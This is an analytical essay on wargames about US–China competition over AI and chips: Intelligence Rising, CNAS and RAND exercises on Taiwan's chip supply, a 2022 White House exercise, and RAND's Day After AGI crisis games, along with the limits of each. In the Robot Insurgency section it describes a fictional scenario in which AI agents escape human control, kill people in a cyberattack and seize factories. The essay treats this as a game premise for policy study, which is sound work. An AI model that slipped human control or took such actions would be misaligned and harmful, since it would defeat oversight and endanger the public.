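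At one point Chinese and American ships sank each other off Taiwan. The facilitator ruled out further AI negotiations for that round, and China had to promise to back down. The conflict ended quickly because the players needed peace for the treaty to go ahead. Taiwan mattered here as a place where the two navies could clash, and none of the published recollections mentions its chip factories.

Then the US team realized that China was close to winning on cyber power alone. It decided to let Alphabet break the agreement by researching autonomous cyber weapons, which would have kept China from a decisive lead. The US had led the effort to create the agreement, but it was behind in cyber power and became the first government to abandon it.

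Alphabet went further than the US team had agreed to. Its player had begun to worry that an outside company would build transformative AI first, and reasoned that Alphabet had the most researchers and had done the most safety work. Alphabet therefore researched human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI. It did so publicly because the player did not understand how secret actions worked. The player also thought the research would complete the technology, but one more step remained. The US team had already used both its actions for the turn, so it could do nothing.

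China attacked at once, committing 3 points of hard power to a strike on Alphabet's headquarters in California and 7 points of cyber power to damage the company's servers and block an American military response. If each point gave one die that succeeded on a 5 or a 6, the cyber attack had a 94 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 70 percent for the military strike. The recollections don't include how many successes China needed, but its secret investment had clearly made the cyber attack stronger than the military strike.

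The China player at first considered only anonymous cyberattacks. In a private conversation, Gruetzemacher mentioned that other countries would condone military force, and the player then added the strike. The most dramatic move in the game was therefore partly a response to what the facilitator said. A different facilitator might have said that other countries would be appalled, and the player might then have used only cyberattacks.

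The attack left Alphabet with a single unit of research talent to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. By then, the United States had elected a populist president. The US team offered to submit to a Chinese-led coalition, but the roll failed and Congress did not approve. The president ordered a nuclear strike on China's technology companies and cyber forces. The strike failed because China's cyber network was already too widely distributed, and China gained its decisive advantage. It then spent years checking the safety of a broad set of AI services before deploying them. A final roll of a ten-sided die determined that the deployment was safe, and China used the services to establish communist rule over the world.

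This game shows several patterns that the facilitators describe as recurring: the secret build-up, the close partnership with Tencent, the broken agreement and the attack on the front-runner. It also fits their description of China as careful about safety, at least once China had won. But it is poor evidence of how a country responds to a chip shortage. China asked for talent and know-how, and the attack on Alphabet's servers was the closest anyone came to fighting over compute. The game took place more than a year and a half before the October 2022 controls, and the players may not have thought of chips as something to fight over.

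The China player also had doubts about the portrayal. The player thought Chinese officials do behave roughly this way, saying the right things abroad while quietly gaining an advantage. But the player had focused on China's international reputation, and suspected that real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home, a risk the player didn't face in the game.

One US player regretted that the game had no way for everyone to win together, and wanted to see a version that did. The game did not reward cooperation, but this player had wanted to cooperate from the start because it was appealing in itself. When China came close to winning, stopping it felt more important than keeping the agreement. Afterward the player concluded that another team's victory would have been better than a disaster for everyone, and that the US team should have demanded far more before it agreed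 to defect.

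## CNAS and RAND exercises on Taiwan's chip supply

In Intelligence Rising, a team that loses access to Taiwan's chip factories loses part of its research score. CNAS and RAND each ran an exercise about the chip industry itself, with far more detail about who makes chips, who buys them and how long a new factory takes. In both, a country without its own leading-edge factories has to decide how to get chips, as a China team does when it is short of compute in an AI wargame. Neither exercise is about advanced AI. No team trains a model, no discovery ends the game, and the chips go into phones and cars as well as data centers.

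China and the United States both depended on Taiwan, which had about 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. Both scenarios begin in 2025, but CNAS held its game in April 2021 and RAND finished its research in August 2022, before the first US controls on AI chips.

### The CNAS game

CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes an online game with 30 players from government, industry and civil society. The US team acted as a task force of officials from several departments, and the China and Taiwan teams acted as coordinating committees. All three teams received the same scenario, but each had objectives that matched its country's interests. CNAS wanted to learn how China could gain influence or even control over Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war, and what the United States and Taiwan could do about it.

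In the scenario, the United States and China have been building up their own chip industries but still rely on Taiwan for leading-edge chips. A political crisis breaks out over US support for Taiwan. Soon after, three TSMC plants halt production because the code they use to make the most advanced designs has become corrupted. The engineers can't tell whether the cause was a software failure or a cyberattack, so the US team has a reason to suspect Beijing before the China team has done anything. The plants stay shut for two months and lose a sixth of a year's output, which leaves the world short of leading-edge chips.

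The game lasted four turns of one year each and ended in 2029. In each turn, the teams wrote a strategy and chose diplomatic, informational, military, economic and civil actions to carry it out. For every action, they had to name a target (a person, organization or process in a particular country) and explain what effect they wanted. The CNAS staff then decided whether the action succeeded, using rules they had written while building a simplified model of the chip industry. Two teams acting together had a better chance than one acting alone. Random events represented the actions of countries and companies that had no team. CNAS told the players the results of each turn before they planned the next.

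### How the rules handle a cyberattack

The model tracks five indices:

- Public sentiment is the public's support for its government and leaders.
- Technology level is the amount of technology a country uses.
- Company health is the financial condition of the companies in a country.
- Chip output is the number of chips that factories make in a year.
- Chip demand is the number of chips that customers in all sectors need and want.

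The model behind these indices has separate parts for chip design, memory chips, raw materials and manufacturing equipment. CNAS particularly emphasized ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, and gave extra weight to Japanese photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits.

In an example from CNAS, a China team launches a cyberattack (the action) on the air filtration at TSMC's plant in Hsinchu Science Park (the target) to stop the plant from making 2-nanometer chips (the effect). Chip plants need very clean air because dust can ruin a circuit. CNAS staff would first decide whether the attack worked. China would get no bonus for cooperation because it is acting alone.

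As an invented example, suppose customers want 100 leading-edge chips a year and factories make exactly 100, of which 92 come from Taiwan. The Hsinchu plant makes a third of Taiwan's share, and the attack closes it for three months. Output falls by 92 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8 chips. Demand stays at 100, so about 8 orders go unfilled. The financial health of TSMC and of the companies that planned to use those chips gets worse, and countries that can't get the chips may see their technology level fall. Taiwan's public might blame its government or rally behind it, and the CNAS staff would have to judge which was more likely. Public sentiment affected what a team could do, so if the public blamed the government, the Taiwan team could have fewer resources the next year.

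China buys these chips too. If the shortage fell evenly on all customers, Chinese companies would lose the same 8 percent of their orders as American ones, and the China team would have done a lot of damage without catching up. Because the game opened with a shortage, the team would gain more from a deal that gave Chinese buyers priority. Intelligence Rising's single research score can hide this.

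The model counts the chips that factories make each year but has no index for computing power already installed, which is a large gap for a race over AI. The closest measure is its technology level, which covers all the technology a country uses. The model could show that a cyberattack caused a chip shortage, but not how many months the shortage would delay an AI company that already had full data centers.

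### What the China team did

The China team mostly tried to gain a place in the chip industry through spending and bargaining. It offered foreign companies conditional access to Chinese markets, banks and supply chains, according to passages of the CNAS report quoted in Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. It also used money and educational benefits to recruit talented foreigners and subsidized joint research and development.

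The team also applied pressure by keeping up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and on tourism to the island. It bought stakes in TSMC and in foreign chip companies such as ASML, hoping for preferential access to chips. CNAS counts these purchases among the team's more punitive moves, although they look more like an attempt to become a favored customer. The team used its military to support its other moves or to distract from its long-term strategy.

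These moves address different parts of a chip shortage. A stake in TSMC might bring more chips within a year or two, while foreign engineers and joint research would help China make its own, but more slowly. A stake in ASML could matter most, since the lack of EUV machines limits Chinese factories. It would also be hard to get, because a real purchase would need willing sellers and probably the Dutch government's approval. Even a large shareholder can't make a company break export rules. Whether the investment helped in the game depended on how the CNAS staff applied their rules.

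CNAS ran the game once, with the same players throughout. It acknowledges that a single game shows only one possible future, and it added research on how the three countries behave in the real world to strengthen its findings. The research makes the recommendations better informed but the findings harder to use as evidence about players, because some of CNAS's conclusions about China may come from China's actual record rather than from the game. In a press release, CNAS (2022) called China "likely" to use gray zone tactics (coercion short of open war) to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry, which is a stronger claim than one game can support.

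### Why the United States couldn't move the factories

The US team was also behind in chipmaking, and it tried to catch up by asking the Taiwan team to share technology and allow leading-edge factories abroad. The talks failed and left the two teams on worse terms. Barnes (2022) reports in *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* that the US players had assumed Taiwan would go along with their strategy. When the US team wanted to evacuate Taiwanese chip engineers to America, the Taiwan team resisted because it feared a brain drain.

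The Taiwan players saw the chip factories as part of the island's defense. The theory, known as the "silicon shield," is that China and the United States both need Taiwan's chips so badly that an attack would be too risky for Beijing and too damaging for Washington to ignore. The CNAS passages that Zafar quotes compare this to the American promise to protect the oil-producing states of the Persian Gulf in return for oil. The Taiwan team tried to make the United States more dependent on TSMC, and a factory in America would have reduced that dependence. The team also tried to make China more dependent, partly to discourage Chinese companies from developing their own production. It tried to give European countries a stake in the industry as well.

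Martijn Rasser, who wrote the report with Becca Wasser and Hannah Kelley, told Barnes that the long-term answer was for Taiwan to spread its chipmaking abroad in exchange for stronger security guarantees. Taiwan would find this trade difficult to accept because it couldn't easily get the factories and engineers back if a later American president abandoned the guarantee. The US players would have needed to offer something equally hard to undo, such as troops stationed on the island, but that might have started the war the game was designed to avoid.

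TSMC might have been more flexible than the Taiwan team, which represented the whole island. The company was already building a plant in Arizona when CNAS published its report. But the team was defending the most advanced production, which CNAS concluded Taiwan would probably want to keep on the island.

Wasser told Barnes that whatever the United States tried to do alone in the game "really fell flat", so the report's main advice is to work with allies. The advice is sensible, but the game's rules helped produce the evidence for it. The CNAS staff gave joint actions a higher chance of success, partly because sanctions work better when several countries join in. Still, this put a US team acting alone at a disadvantage before anyone judged the quality of its plan. The failed talks are better evidence because they depended on what the Taiwan players wanted.

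### Did the ban on war make China patient?

CNAS designed the game to explore how China could act below the threshold of war, and it found that China would probably use such tactics. Because of that design, the absence of an invasion is very weak evidence of what a China team would do if it were free to choose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, where China teams could use force, some seized TSMC's factories.

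The rule against war explains less about which peaceful moves the China team preferred. A team that has to avoid war can still sabotage factories, and CNAS's own example of an action is a cyberattack on one. Barnes mentions cyberoperations among the tactics that CNAS took from the game, so the team may have been more aggressive than its economic moves suggest. But much of what it did was meant to get chips and expertise from a working industry, and China's dependence on TSMC is a good reason to do that even without the rule.

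The timing also favored patience. A team with four one-year turns can recruit engineers in the first year and hope to benefit by the third, and nothing in the scenario would have made 2029 too late. In a race to build transformative AI, by contrast, a China team may believe that it has to stop the leader within a year or lose for good. Adding that deadline to the CNAS game could have changed the team's behavior even if war had still not been an option. Separating the effect of the deadline from that of the option of war would take at least four versions of the game, one for each combination of the two, and several runs of each version.

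Some China specialists doubt that allowing war would have led to an invasion over chips. Bonny Lin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Barnes that chips would not be among the top three factors in a Chinese decision to use force against Taiwan. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) makes the same case, pointing out that Beijing's desire to annex the island is decades older than TSMC, which opened in 1987. It also argues that Xi Jinping would almost certainly not accept Taiwan's permanent separation in exchange for a reliable supply of chips.

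This is strong evidence that Beijing cares more about Taiwan than about chips, but weaker evidence that chips could never affect when China acts. The article acknowledges that wanting a secure chip supply could in theory push China toward war. The argument applies to Intelligence Rising at least as much as to the CNAS game, because players who spend an afternoon competing over technology, without a briefing on the civil war, will naturally see Taiwan as a place with chip factories.

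The Global Taiwan Institute also objects that CNAS never explains how gray zone tactics would give China control of the industry. Such tactics have had some success in the South China Sea, but economic punishment of Australia backfired, and years of pressure on Taiwan did not stop voters from twice electing a president whom Beijing opposed. Coercion short of war works only if people in Taiwan eventually make the decisions that Beijing wants. In the game, a player could write "preferential access to semiconductors" as the intended effect of an investment, and the CNAS staff had to decide whether it happened, which is the step that the Institute says the report leaves unexplained.

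### RAND: the United States loses its supply

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which the United States was the country cut off from chips. The players came from the executive branch, Congress and industries that rely on chips, and each group formed its own team on the American side. RAND's facilitators scripted the moves of China, Taiwan and the rest of the world. The exercise was mainly meant to show the players how difficult the problem was, not to test them against an opponent who could respond.

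In the scenario, set in 2025, China demands that Taiwan give up self-government. Chinese ships and aircraft begin inspecting all cargo going to and from the island, in what Beijing calls a quarantine. Most goods still get through, but Beijing forbids Taiwan to export high-end chips to the United States, because Chinese military leaders fear that Washington will use them to develop new weapons. The ban closely resembles the controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022, with the two countries' roles largely reversed.

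After about a year, the story splits into two scenarios. In the peaceful scenario, Taiwan agrees to unify with the mainland, and China takes over TSMC's factories without interrupting production. Skilled workers then begin to flee the island. In the contested scenario, Taiwan refuses. It asks the United States not to intervene, orders its forces to stand down, and tries to placate both sides by halting exports of high-end chips to everyone. China responds by cutting off nearly all of Taiwan's fuel imports, and all chip production stops. Taiwan threatens to destroy the factories if China invades.

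The difference is easiest to see in who controls the factories. RAND's figures cover high-end logic chips, the kind that do calculations, with features smaller than 22 nanometers. Setting the world's capacity before the crisis at 100 gives:

| Who controls the capacity | Before the crisis | Taiwan agrees to unify | Taiwan refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 43 | 2 |
| United States and Europe | 44 | 44 | 44 |
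| Everyone else | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total in operation | 100 | 100 | 59 |

Taiwan's share of chips below 10 nanometers was more than 90 percent, so the world loses nearly all its leading-edge production in the contested scenario. It also loses 35 percent of its capacity for simpler logic chips.

### The options RAND's players considered

The three American teams met in separate rooms, as they might in a real crisis, when officials and companies don't always talk to each other. Each received a diagram with suggested responses but could propose others. The teams agreed on a course of action and reported it to the whole group, and the facilitators decided whether it had worked. The peaceful scenario had one decision point, when Taiwan's skilled workers began to leave. The contested scenario had two, one after Taiwan stopped exporting high-end chips and one after China cut off Taiwan's fuel.

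In the peaceful scenario, the government players saw a serious threat and favored strong, immediate action, such as keeping American chip designs away from factories that now belonged to China. The industry players wanted to continue business as usual. In the short run, they worried more about hasty action by Washington than about Chinese ownership of TSMC. They had no interest in making it easier for Taiwanese engineers to immigrate, because they wanted a stable workforce in the factories that supplied them. They accepted, however, that they would eventually need other suppliers. Martin and colleagues judge that none of the recommended actions would have made the United States less vulnerable in the near term.

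The disagreement faded in the contested scenario. With chips running out, even industry wanted the government to decide which American customers would get the remaining supply, a degree of intervention not seen since World War II.

Many players had not realized how much the United States depended on Taiwan, and their first impulse was to ask for more analysis. Their next ideas had practical problems:

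- Stockpiling chips would not help much, because companies design a high-end chip for a particular product. A processor for one smartwatch is useless in another.
- Recycling old chips runs into the same difficulty.
- New factories would take the United States and its allies two to five years to build and equip, even on optimistic assumptions about permits, machines and workers. Training enough people to run them could take longer.

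That left three choices. The United States could accept Beijing's demands and effectively abandon Taiwan's autonomy. It could support Taiwan and endure years of economic decline, perhaps a depression. Or it could go to war, which RAND had excluded. The description of the final decision point mentions breaking the quarantine by force as something teams could consider, but the rest of the report is clear that war was not an option. Martin and colleagues conclude that the players found no good short-term response in either scenario.

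The conclusion follows almost directly from how RAND set up the exercise. The shortage hit within weeks, a factory would take years to build, stockpiles didn't work and fighting was not allowed, so the players could only give in or endure the shortage. They did provide evidence of how unprepared they were, and of how far apart companies and officials could be until the shortage became severe.

The claim that China would have the advantage is less well supported. Martin and colleagues suggest that China might cope better with a long disruption because its government can direct the whole economy. But they did no detailed economic modeling and did not analyze how quickly China could copy Western chipmaking machines. By the figures in the table, if Taiwan's factories stopped, the United States and Europe would still have 22 times as much high-end capacity as China. That makes it doubtful that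 China would be better supplied, although Western companies would still face a severe shortage because factories can't easily switch from one product to another.

In the RAND exercise, the script had China cut off Taiwan's fuel, which shut down TSMC. This turned a partial loss of chips into a total one for every country, including China, and Chinese exporters would have lost customers in the recession that followed. A person playing China might have noticed these consequences before cutting off the fuel, but no player had to justify the choice. In the CNAS game, the China team invested in TSMC to get more chips from it. A real government might do either. Martin and colleagues suggest separate teams for China, Taiwan and other countries in future games.

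### What each exercise could learn about the side behind

In the CNAS game, the China team was behind in chipmaking and had several years to catch up, and the Taiwan team could refuse. The game could show which routes to more chips the players thought of and how they combined them. Because only one group played, it couldn't show whether another group would have chosen the same routes. It also couldn't show how badly things would have had to go before the China team wanted a war.

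RAND's exercise provides no evidence of how China behaves when it is behind, because the facilitators wrote China's moves in advance. But it did put players in the position of a country that a rival has cut off from advanced chips. The CNAS game didn't, since its opening shortage affected everyone. The best evidence in either exercise of how people react to an export ban therefore comes from RAND's American players, who played Americans.

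Some of the RAND players' reactions might also apply to China. A company that needs chips wants to keep buying them from whoever makes them, even when its government would prefer a safer supplier. Something similar happened in China in 2026, when Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 while ByteDance and Tencent were buying it. The problem with stockpiling applies less well, because many companies can use the same Nvidia chip in their data centers, whereas a phone processor fits one phone. A country that expects a ban on AI chips can buy them early and use them for some years. China has also had years of warning, while RAND's players had almost none.

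The Taiwan team in the CNAS game thought America's dependence on Taiwan's chips made Taiwan safer, and it refused to move the factories. Martin and colleagues think this dependence may make Taiwan less safe, because allies facing a depression could lose the will to resist China. They recommend encouraging TSMC to move some production abroad, and they expect the prospect of firmer allied support to be a powerful incentive for Taiwan. However, the CNAS team, the only one to play Taiwan in either exercise, turned down a similar proposal.

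Whether needing Taiwan's chips makes the United States more willing to defend the island depends partly on whether Americans expect the supply to continue under Chinese rule. They have a reason to defend Taiwan if they think China would withhold the chips, but if they expect trade to continue, the quickest way to end a shortage is to let China have the island. In RAND's scenario of a peaceful takeover, industry players leaned toward expecting trade to continue. Some government players' first reaction was to look for a military response, even though Taiwan had agreed to unify and the factories were still running.

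## White House and RAND crisis exercises on advanced AI

Some exercises on advanced AI have no China team. The players act as American officials, and the designers decide in advance what China does, as RAND did in its exercise on Taiwan's chip supply. These games show how Americans, some of them former senior officials, react when a rival seems about to catch up or pull ahead, but they can't show how people playing China would behave.

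### The 2022 Situation Room exercise

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gathered officials from several agencies in the White House Situation Room to work through how an AI arms race with China might go and how the government would respond. The possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI (here, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), according to The Verge's January 2026 interview *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. The results are classified, but Sullivan has revealed one of the exercise's premises.

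The Verge asked Sullivan whether private-sector interests had won out over the government's in any scenario. He answered that he and his colleagues had not considered that the United States might roll back its own export controls, so their scenarios assumed the policy would continue. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said.

The assumption was reasonable at the time. The first Trump administration had also restricted chip technology, and Sullivan saw Biden's controls as an extension of that administration's policy. As late as January 2025, he told Bloomberg that technology executives "by and large" accepted the need for the controls. Over the following year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded President Trump to allow sales of the H200 chip to China, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut.

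If a scenario fixes the export controls in advance, China can only look for ways around them. If Washington might lift the ban, China can also wait for the next election, offer something in exchange, or let American chip companies argue its case. Lobbying by the companies requires almost no effort from Beijing, and it produced the H200 decision. A scenario that leaves out this option makes China look more cornered than it was, and so might lead officials to expect more desperate behavior.

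The premise also means that the American players don't have to deal with an argument they would have faced in office. Nvidia objected in 2022 that it would lose a lot of money if it couldn't sell its best chips to China. Sullivan points out that the company was then worth less than $400 billion and is now worth several trillion, which he takes as evidence that the controls did American firms no lasting harm. The growth does show that Nvidia could prosper without those sales, but the company could still want them, and its higher value makes it harder for a president to ignore.

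Sullivan, who has a stake in this debate because he helped design the controls, calls the H200 decision a gift to China. He thinks China's main constraint is chips, not power, money or talent. But few H200s had reached China by the middle of 2026, partly because Beijing was restricting imports. The H200 decision showed that past American policy was a poor guide to later policy, and an exercise that considered only which exports Washington would allow could also have missed Beijing's import restrictions.

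No exercise can vary everything, and officials planning for a crisis will usually start from current policy. Running one scenario twice, with the export controls and then without them, would have been a simple check. If the officials' plan worked only with the controls, they would have learned that it depended on a rule the next president could change.

### How RAND's Day After AGI exercises work

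RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs a series of crisis games called Day After AGI, adapted from an older RAND method for studying national security crises. The center expects US policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for all of them in advance. It therefore wants to learn what officials would wish they had prepared.

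*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as a two-hour game for ten to 16 players that needs no preparation. In the version for government crises, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who meet without the president to agree on advice. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting.

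The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and takes their questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means for US security, review courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, they receive news that usually makes the crisis worse, and repeat the discussion. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done years earlier to prevent the crisis.

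Players represent their assigned departments' interests but don't have to follow them strictly. For example, a player acting as Secretary of Commerce can argue for a chip policy the department would oppose. This makes the discussion freer but also makes it hard to tell whether a recommendation comes from the role or the person.

The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that everything else is as it is today unless the scenario specifies a change. The export controls in a Day After game are therefore the ones in force when the group meets. RAND published its Two Moonshots report in October 2025, before Washington eased its policy on the H200, so a group playing the same scenario now would start from looser rules. Unlike in Sullivan's exercise, players can recommend changing the controls. Whether they think of doing so may depend on the staff's list of options,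 since two hours leave little time to come up with others.

In RAND's exercise, China can't react to what the players recommend. RAND writes both briefings beforehand, so a group that proposes sabotaging Chinese data centers gets the same second-turn crisis as one that proposes talks. Neither dice nor a facilitator determines whether a chip ban works, so the facilitator's opinion of Chinese industry, which can matter a lot in Intelligence Rising, has no effect here. However, a reckless recommendation also has no consequences in the game.

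A notetaker records the discussion, looking for the issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities they wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought the government should write. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all the runs of a scenario. This is more systematic than relying on facilitators' memories, as the Intelligence Rising study mostly did. But notetakers who look for missing capabilities will find some in every crisis, so it is unsurprising that RAND's reports conclude the government needs more of them. The notes would be more useful for studying escalation if they also included a vote at the end of each turn.

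### How many games, and who played

In October 2025 Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour game. By mid-2026 the web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI gave the number of simulations as "hundreds".

RAND has published findings from only some of these exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games with 119 participants. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, mostly about problems such as AI displacing workers faster than the safety net can cope. So the scenarios RAND has run most often are not about a race with China.

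| Scenario | Runs | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a 12-month program to reach AGI |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | China leads in an AI system for cyber operations |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | 26 together | Advanced AI disrupts the economy |

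RAND recruits officials whose agencies deal with AI or might have to, along with former officials and analysts from universities and think tanks. The Robot Insurgency report gives an unusually detailed breakdown of its participants. Of the 50 people in its four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. One group consisted of eleven officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts. A former deputy secretary who has attended real meetings of this kind may well give different advice from a junior analyst playing a cabinet member, but RAND reports the groups' views together.

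RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the staff options between those runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible for collecting ideas, but it means two groups could disagree because they had different people or because they were given different options.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold it believes is AGI.

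The United States is not clearly behind in either turn. The first turn gives players reason to fear they soon will be, and the second suggests that an American company may already have developed advanced AI. The game therefore tests how Americans respond to the threat of losing a lead more than how they behave after losing it.

The participants debated what was holding American AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they identified ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Chips and export controls do not appear in RAND's summary of the six runs, either among the staff's options or among the measures participants favored. Some participants wanted to counter China's progress, which could have included tighter export controls but could equally have meant sabotage or cyberattacks.

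These preferences fit the problems of a country that can buy the best chips. An American company with money may still have to wait for electricity, so it makes sense to look at energy rules. The preferences fit a 12-month deadline less well, because power plants and grid connections often take longer than a year. New money can help sooner if a company uses it to take over computing power that other customers were renting, and opening a government database could help within weeks. A group that believed in the deadline should have spent most of its time on faster measures like these.

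### What could $200 billion buy?

The participants recognized that they had to judge whether China's timetable was technically believable, and they wanted a government able to make that judgment. One way to start is to compare chip supply with the program's budget. Bresnick's figure for 2026, about when a scenario played in 2025 would take place, is 750,000 new Huawei AI chips. At $25,000 per chip, a price assumed only for easy arithmetic, the entire year's production would cost less than $19 billion, under a tenth of that budget.

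China could spend the rest on data centers, researchers, smuggled chips and rented computing power in other countries. It could also build chip factories, but they would not produce anything within the 12 months. The shortage of chips would soon limit what the money could buy. If so, American officials trying to slow the program would achieve more by closing the smuggling and rental routes than by worrying about the size of the $200 billion budget.

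This argument depends on AGI needing a lot of compute. A better algorithm could make China's existing data centers sufficient, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company can follow an American one within months. The intelligence report in the scenario might mean that Beijing has found such an algorithm, or only that an official has made an ambitious promise. The exercise had no China team to tell the facilitator which was true and how it planned to spend the money, so participants had to guess at the reasoning of an opponent whose decision and deadline RAND had written.

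Participants faced a similar difficulty with the American company. A firm asking for public support has a reason to announce that it has reached AGI, and the definition is loose enough that the claim is hard to refute. Smith and colleagues note that some people define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others emphasize how quickly it could become superhuman. Predd and colleagues found that participants' definitions affected how much time they thought they had. An official who thinks AGI means the equivalent of a very good office worker can take months to respond, but an official who thinks it means a system that will soon improve itself has to act faster.

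The company's request brings private interests into the game, which Sullivan's scenarios apparently did not do in the form that later mattered. But an AI developer gains if China has fewer chips, while a chipmaker gains by selling chips to China. The committee would face a much harder choice in a third turn where a chipmaker offered to fund the American program in return for permission to sell to China.

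### The value of being first

The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favored more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could help American AI development but also make a crisis or war with China more likely.

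Whether a participant supports an American operation against Chinese data centers can depend on how long they expect a Chinese lead in AI to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the operation would cut the chance that China reaches AGI first from 40 percent to 20 percent but add a 5 percent chance of a war whose harm we set at 100. A participant who thinks China would dominate the world forever if it came first might put the harm of that outcome at 100 too. The operation would then prevent an expected harm of 20 and add an expected harm of 5, so it would look worthwhile. A participant who expects the United States to catch up within a year might put the harm of China coming first at 10, in which case the operation would prevent an expected harm of only 2 and still add 5.

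The two participants agree on every fact about the operation but reach opposite conclusions. In this example, the operation breaks even when the harm from coming second is 25, or a quarter of the harm from a war. People can therefore support an attack without believing in permanent Chinese domination, as long as they think second place would be fairly terrible and are confident that the risk of war is small. An exercise with scripted Chinese moves tests that risk estimate less than any other number in the example.

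Participants also disagreed about safety. Some considered AI's threat to humanity less serious than falling behind China and wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Others put safety first and were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. If the operation in the example also led both countries to skip safety work, it would add a 20 percent chance of a disaster as bad as a war. Its expected harm would rise from 5 to 25, and even the participant who fears permanent Chinese domination should then oppose it.

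Predd and colleagues don't say how many participants were in each camp, so it is unclear which view was more common among people likely to hold power. But after the same briefing, some experienced people wanted a race and others wanted an agreement. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising attributed late attacks on the leading team to the fear that whoever came first would stay on top. Participants here showed the same fear, even though no rule rewarded winning.

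CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) has since argued that neither country would gain dominance merely by building AGI. The country that built it would also have to find valuable tasks that the system could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth, military strength or influence, and it might fail. This is a good argument against treating the breakthrough as the end of the race. The argument is weaker for a system that can improve its successors or break into military networks, since a country could put either ability to use quickly.

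### When nobody knows who attacked

Robot Insurgency produced some of the clearest evidence in the series of how American players treat China under uncertainty, although its scenario isn't about a race. Its first turn opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the players don't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

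In all four runs, the players discussed who was behind the attack, including whether China was involved. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war that would call for a forceful response to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with Beijing to lock down networks. They saw that they could not mobilize against China around Taiwan and ask for its deep cooperation in the same week.

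By the second turn, a group that had chosen to preempt China would have been preparing to fight a country that had nothing to do with the attack and whose help it now needed. Smith and colleagues conclude that Washington should invest in identifying attackers faster. That would help, and so would asking Beijing. A person playing China could have shared evidence of attacks on Chinese systems, or refused and looked guilty. Either response would have given the American players more information than their own suspicions.

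The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would also be useful if China led in cyber operations, because they do not require knowing how China gained its lead or attacking anyone to end it.

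### When China is ahead

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, China has the lead in an AI system for cyber operations, and the American players have to decide how to respond. RAND has run the scenario six times, and in October 2025 Girven listed it among those RAND would report on next. It comes closer than Two Moonshots to putting the Americans behind, although they trail in only one capability and still have more compute.

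Export controls are a weak response to an AI system that already exists, because a ban leaves installed chips running. If the system needed 10,000 chips and China had a million, China could run 100 copies even if Washington stopped every further shipment. Controls might limit how many more copies China could add, or delay the next version, but American networks would need protection long before those effects were felt. A country in this position has more immediate reasons to repair its own software, steal the system, disrupt it or negotiate limits on its use.

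In an August 2026 report, the American think tank CNAS openly recommends some of these options, urging Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft from the leader is also one of the most common moves in Intelligence Rising. Stealing the model's weights would make sense for the United States, which has so much compute that it could run far more copies than the Chinese developer could. Reverse engineering would take longer, but might be the only choice if China kept the weights secure.

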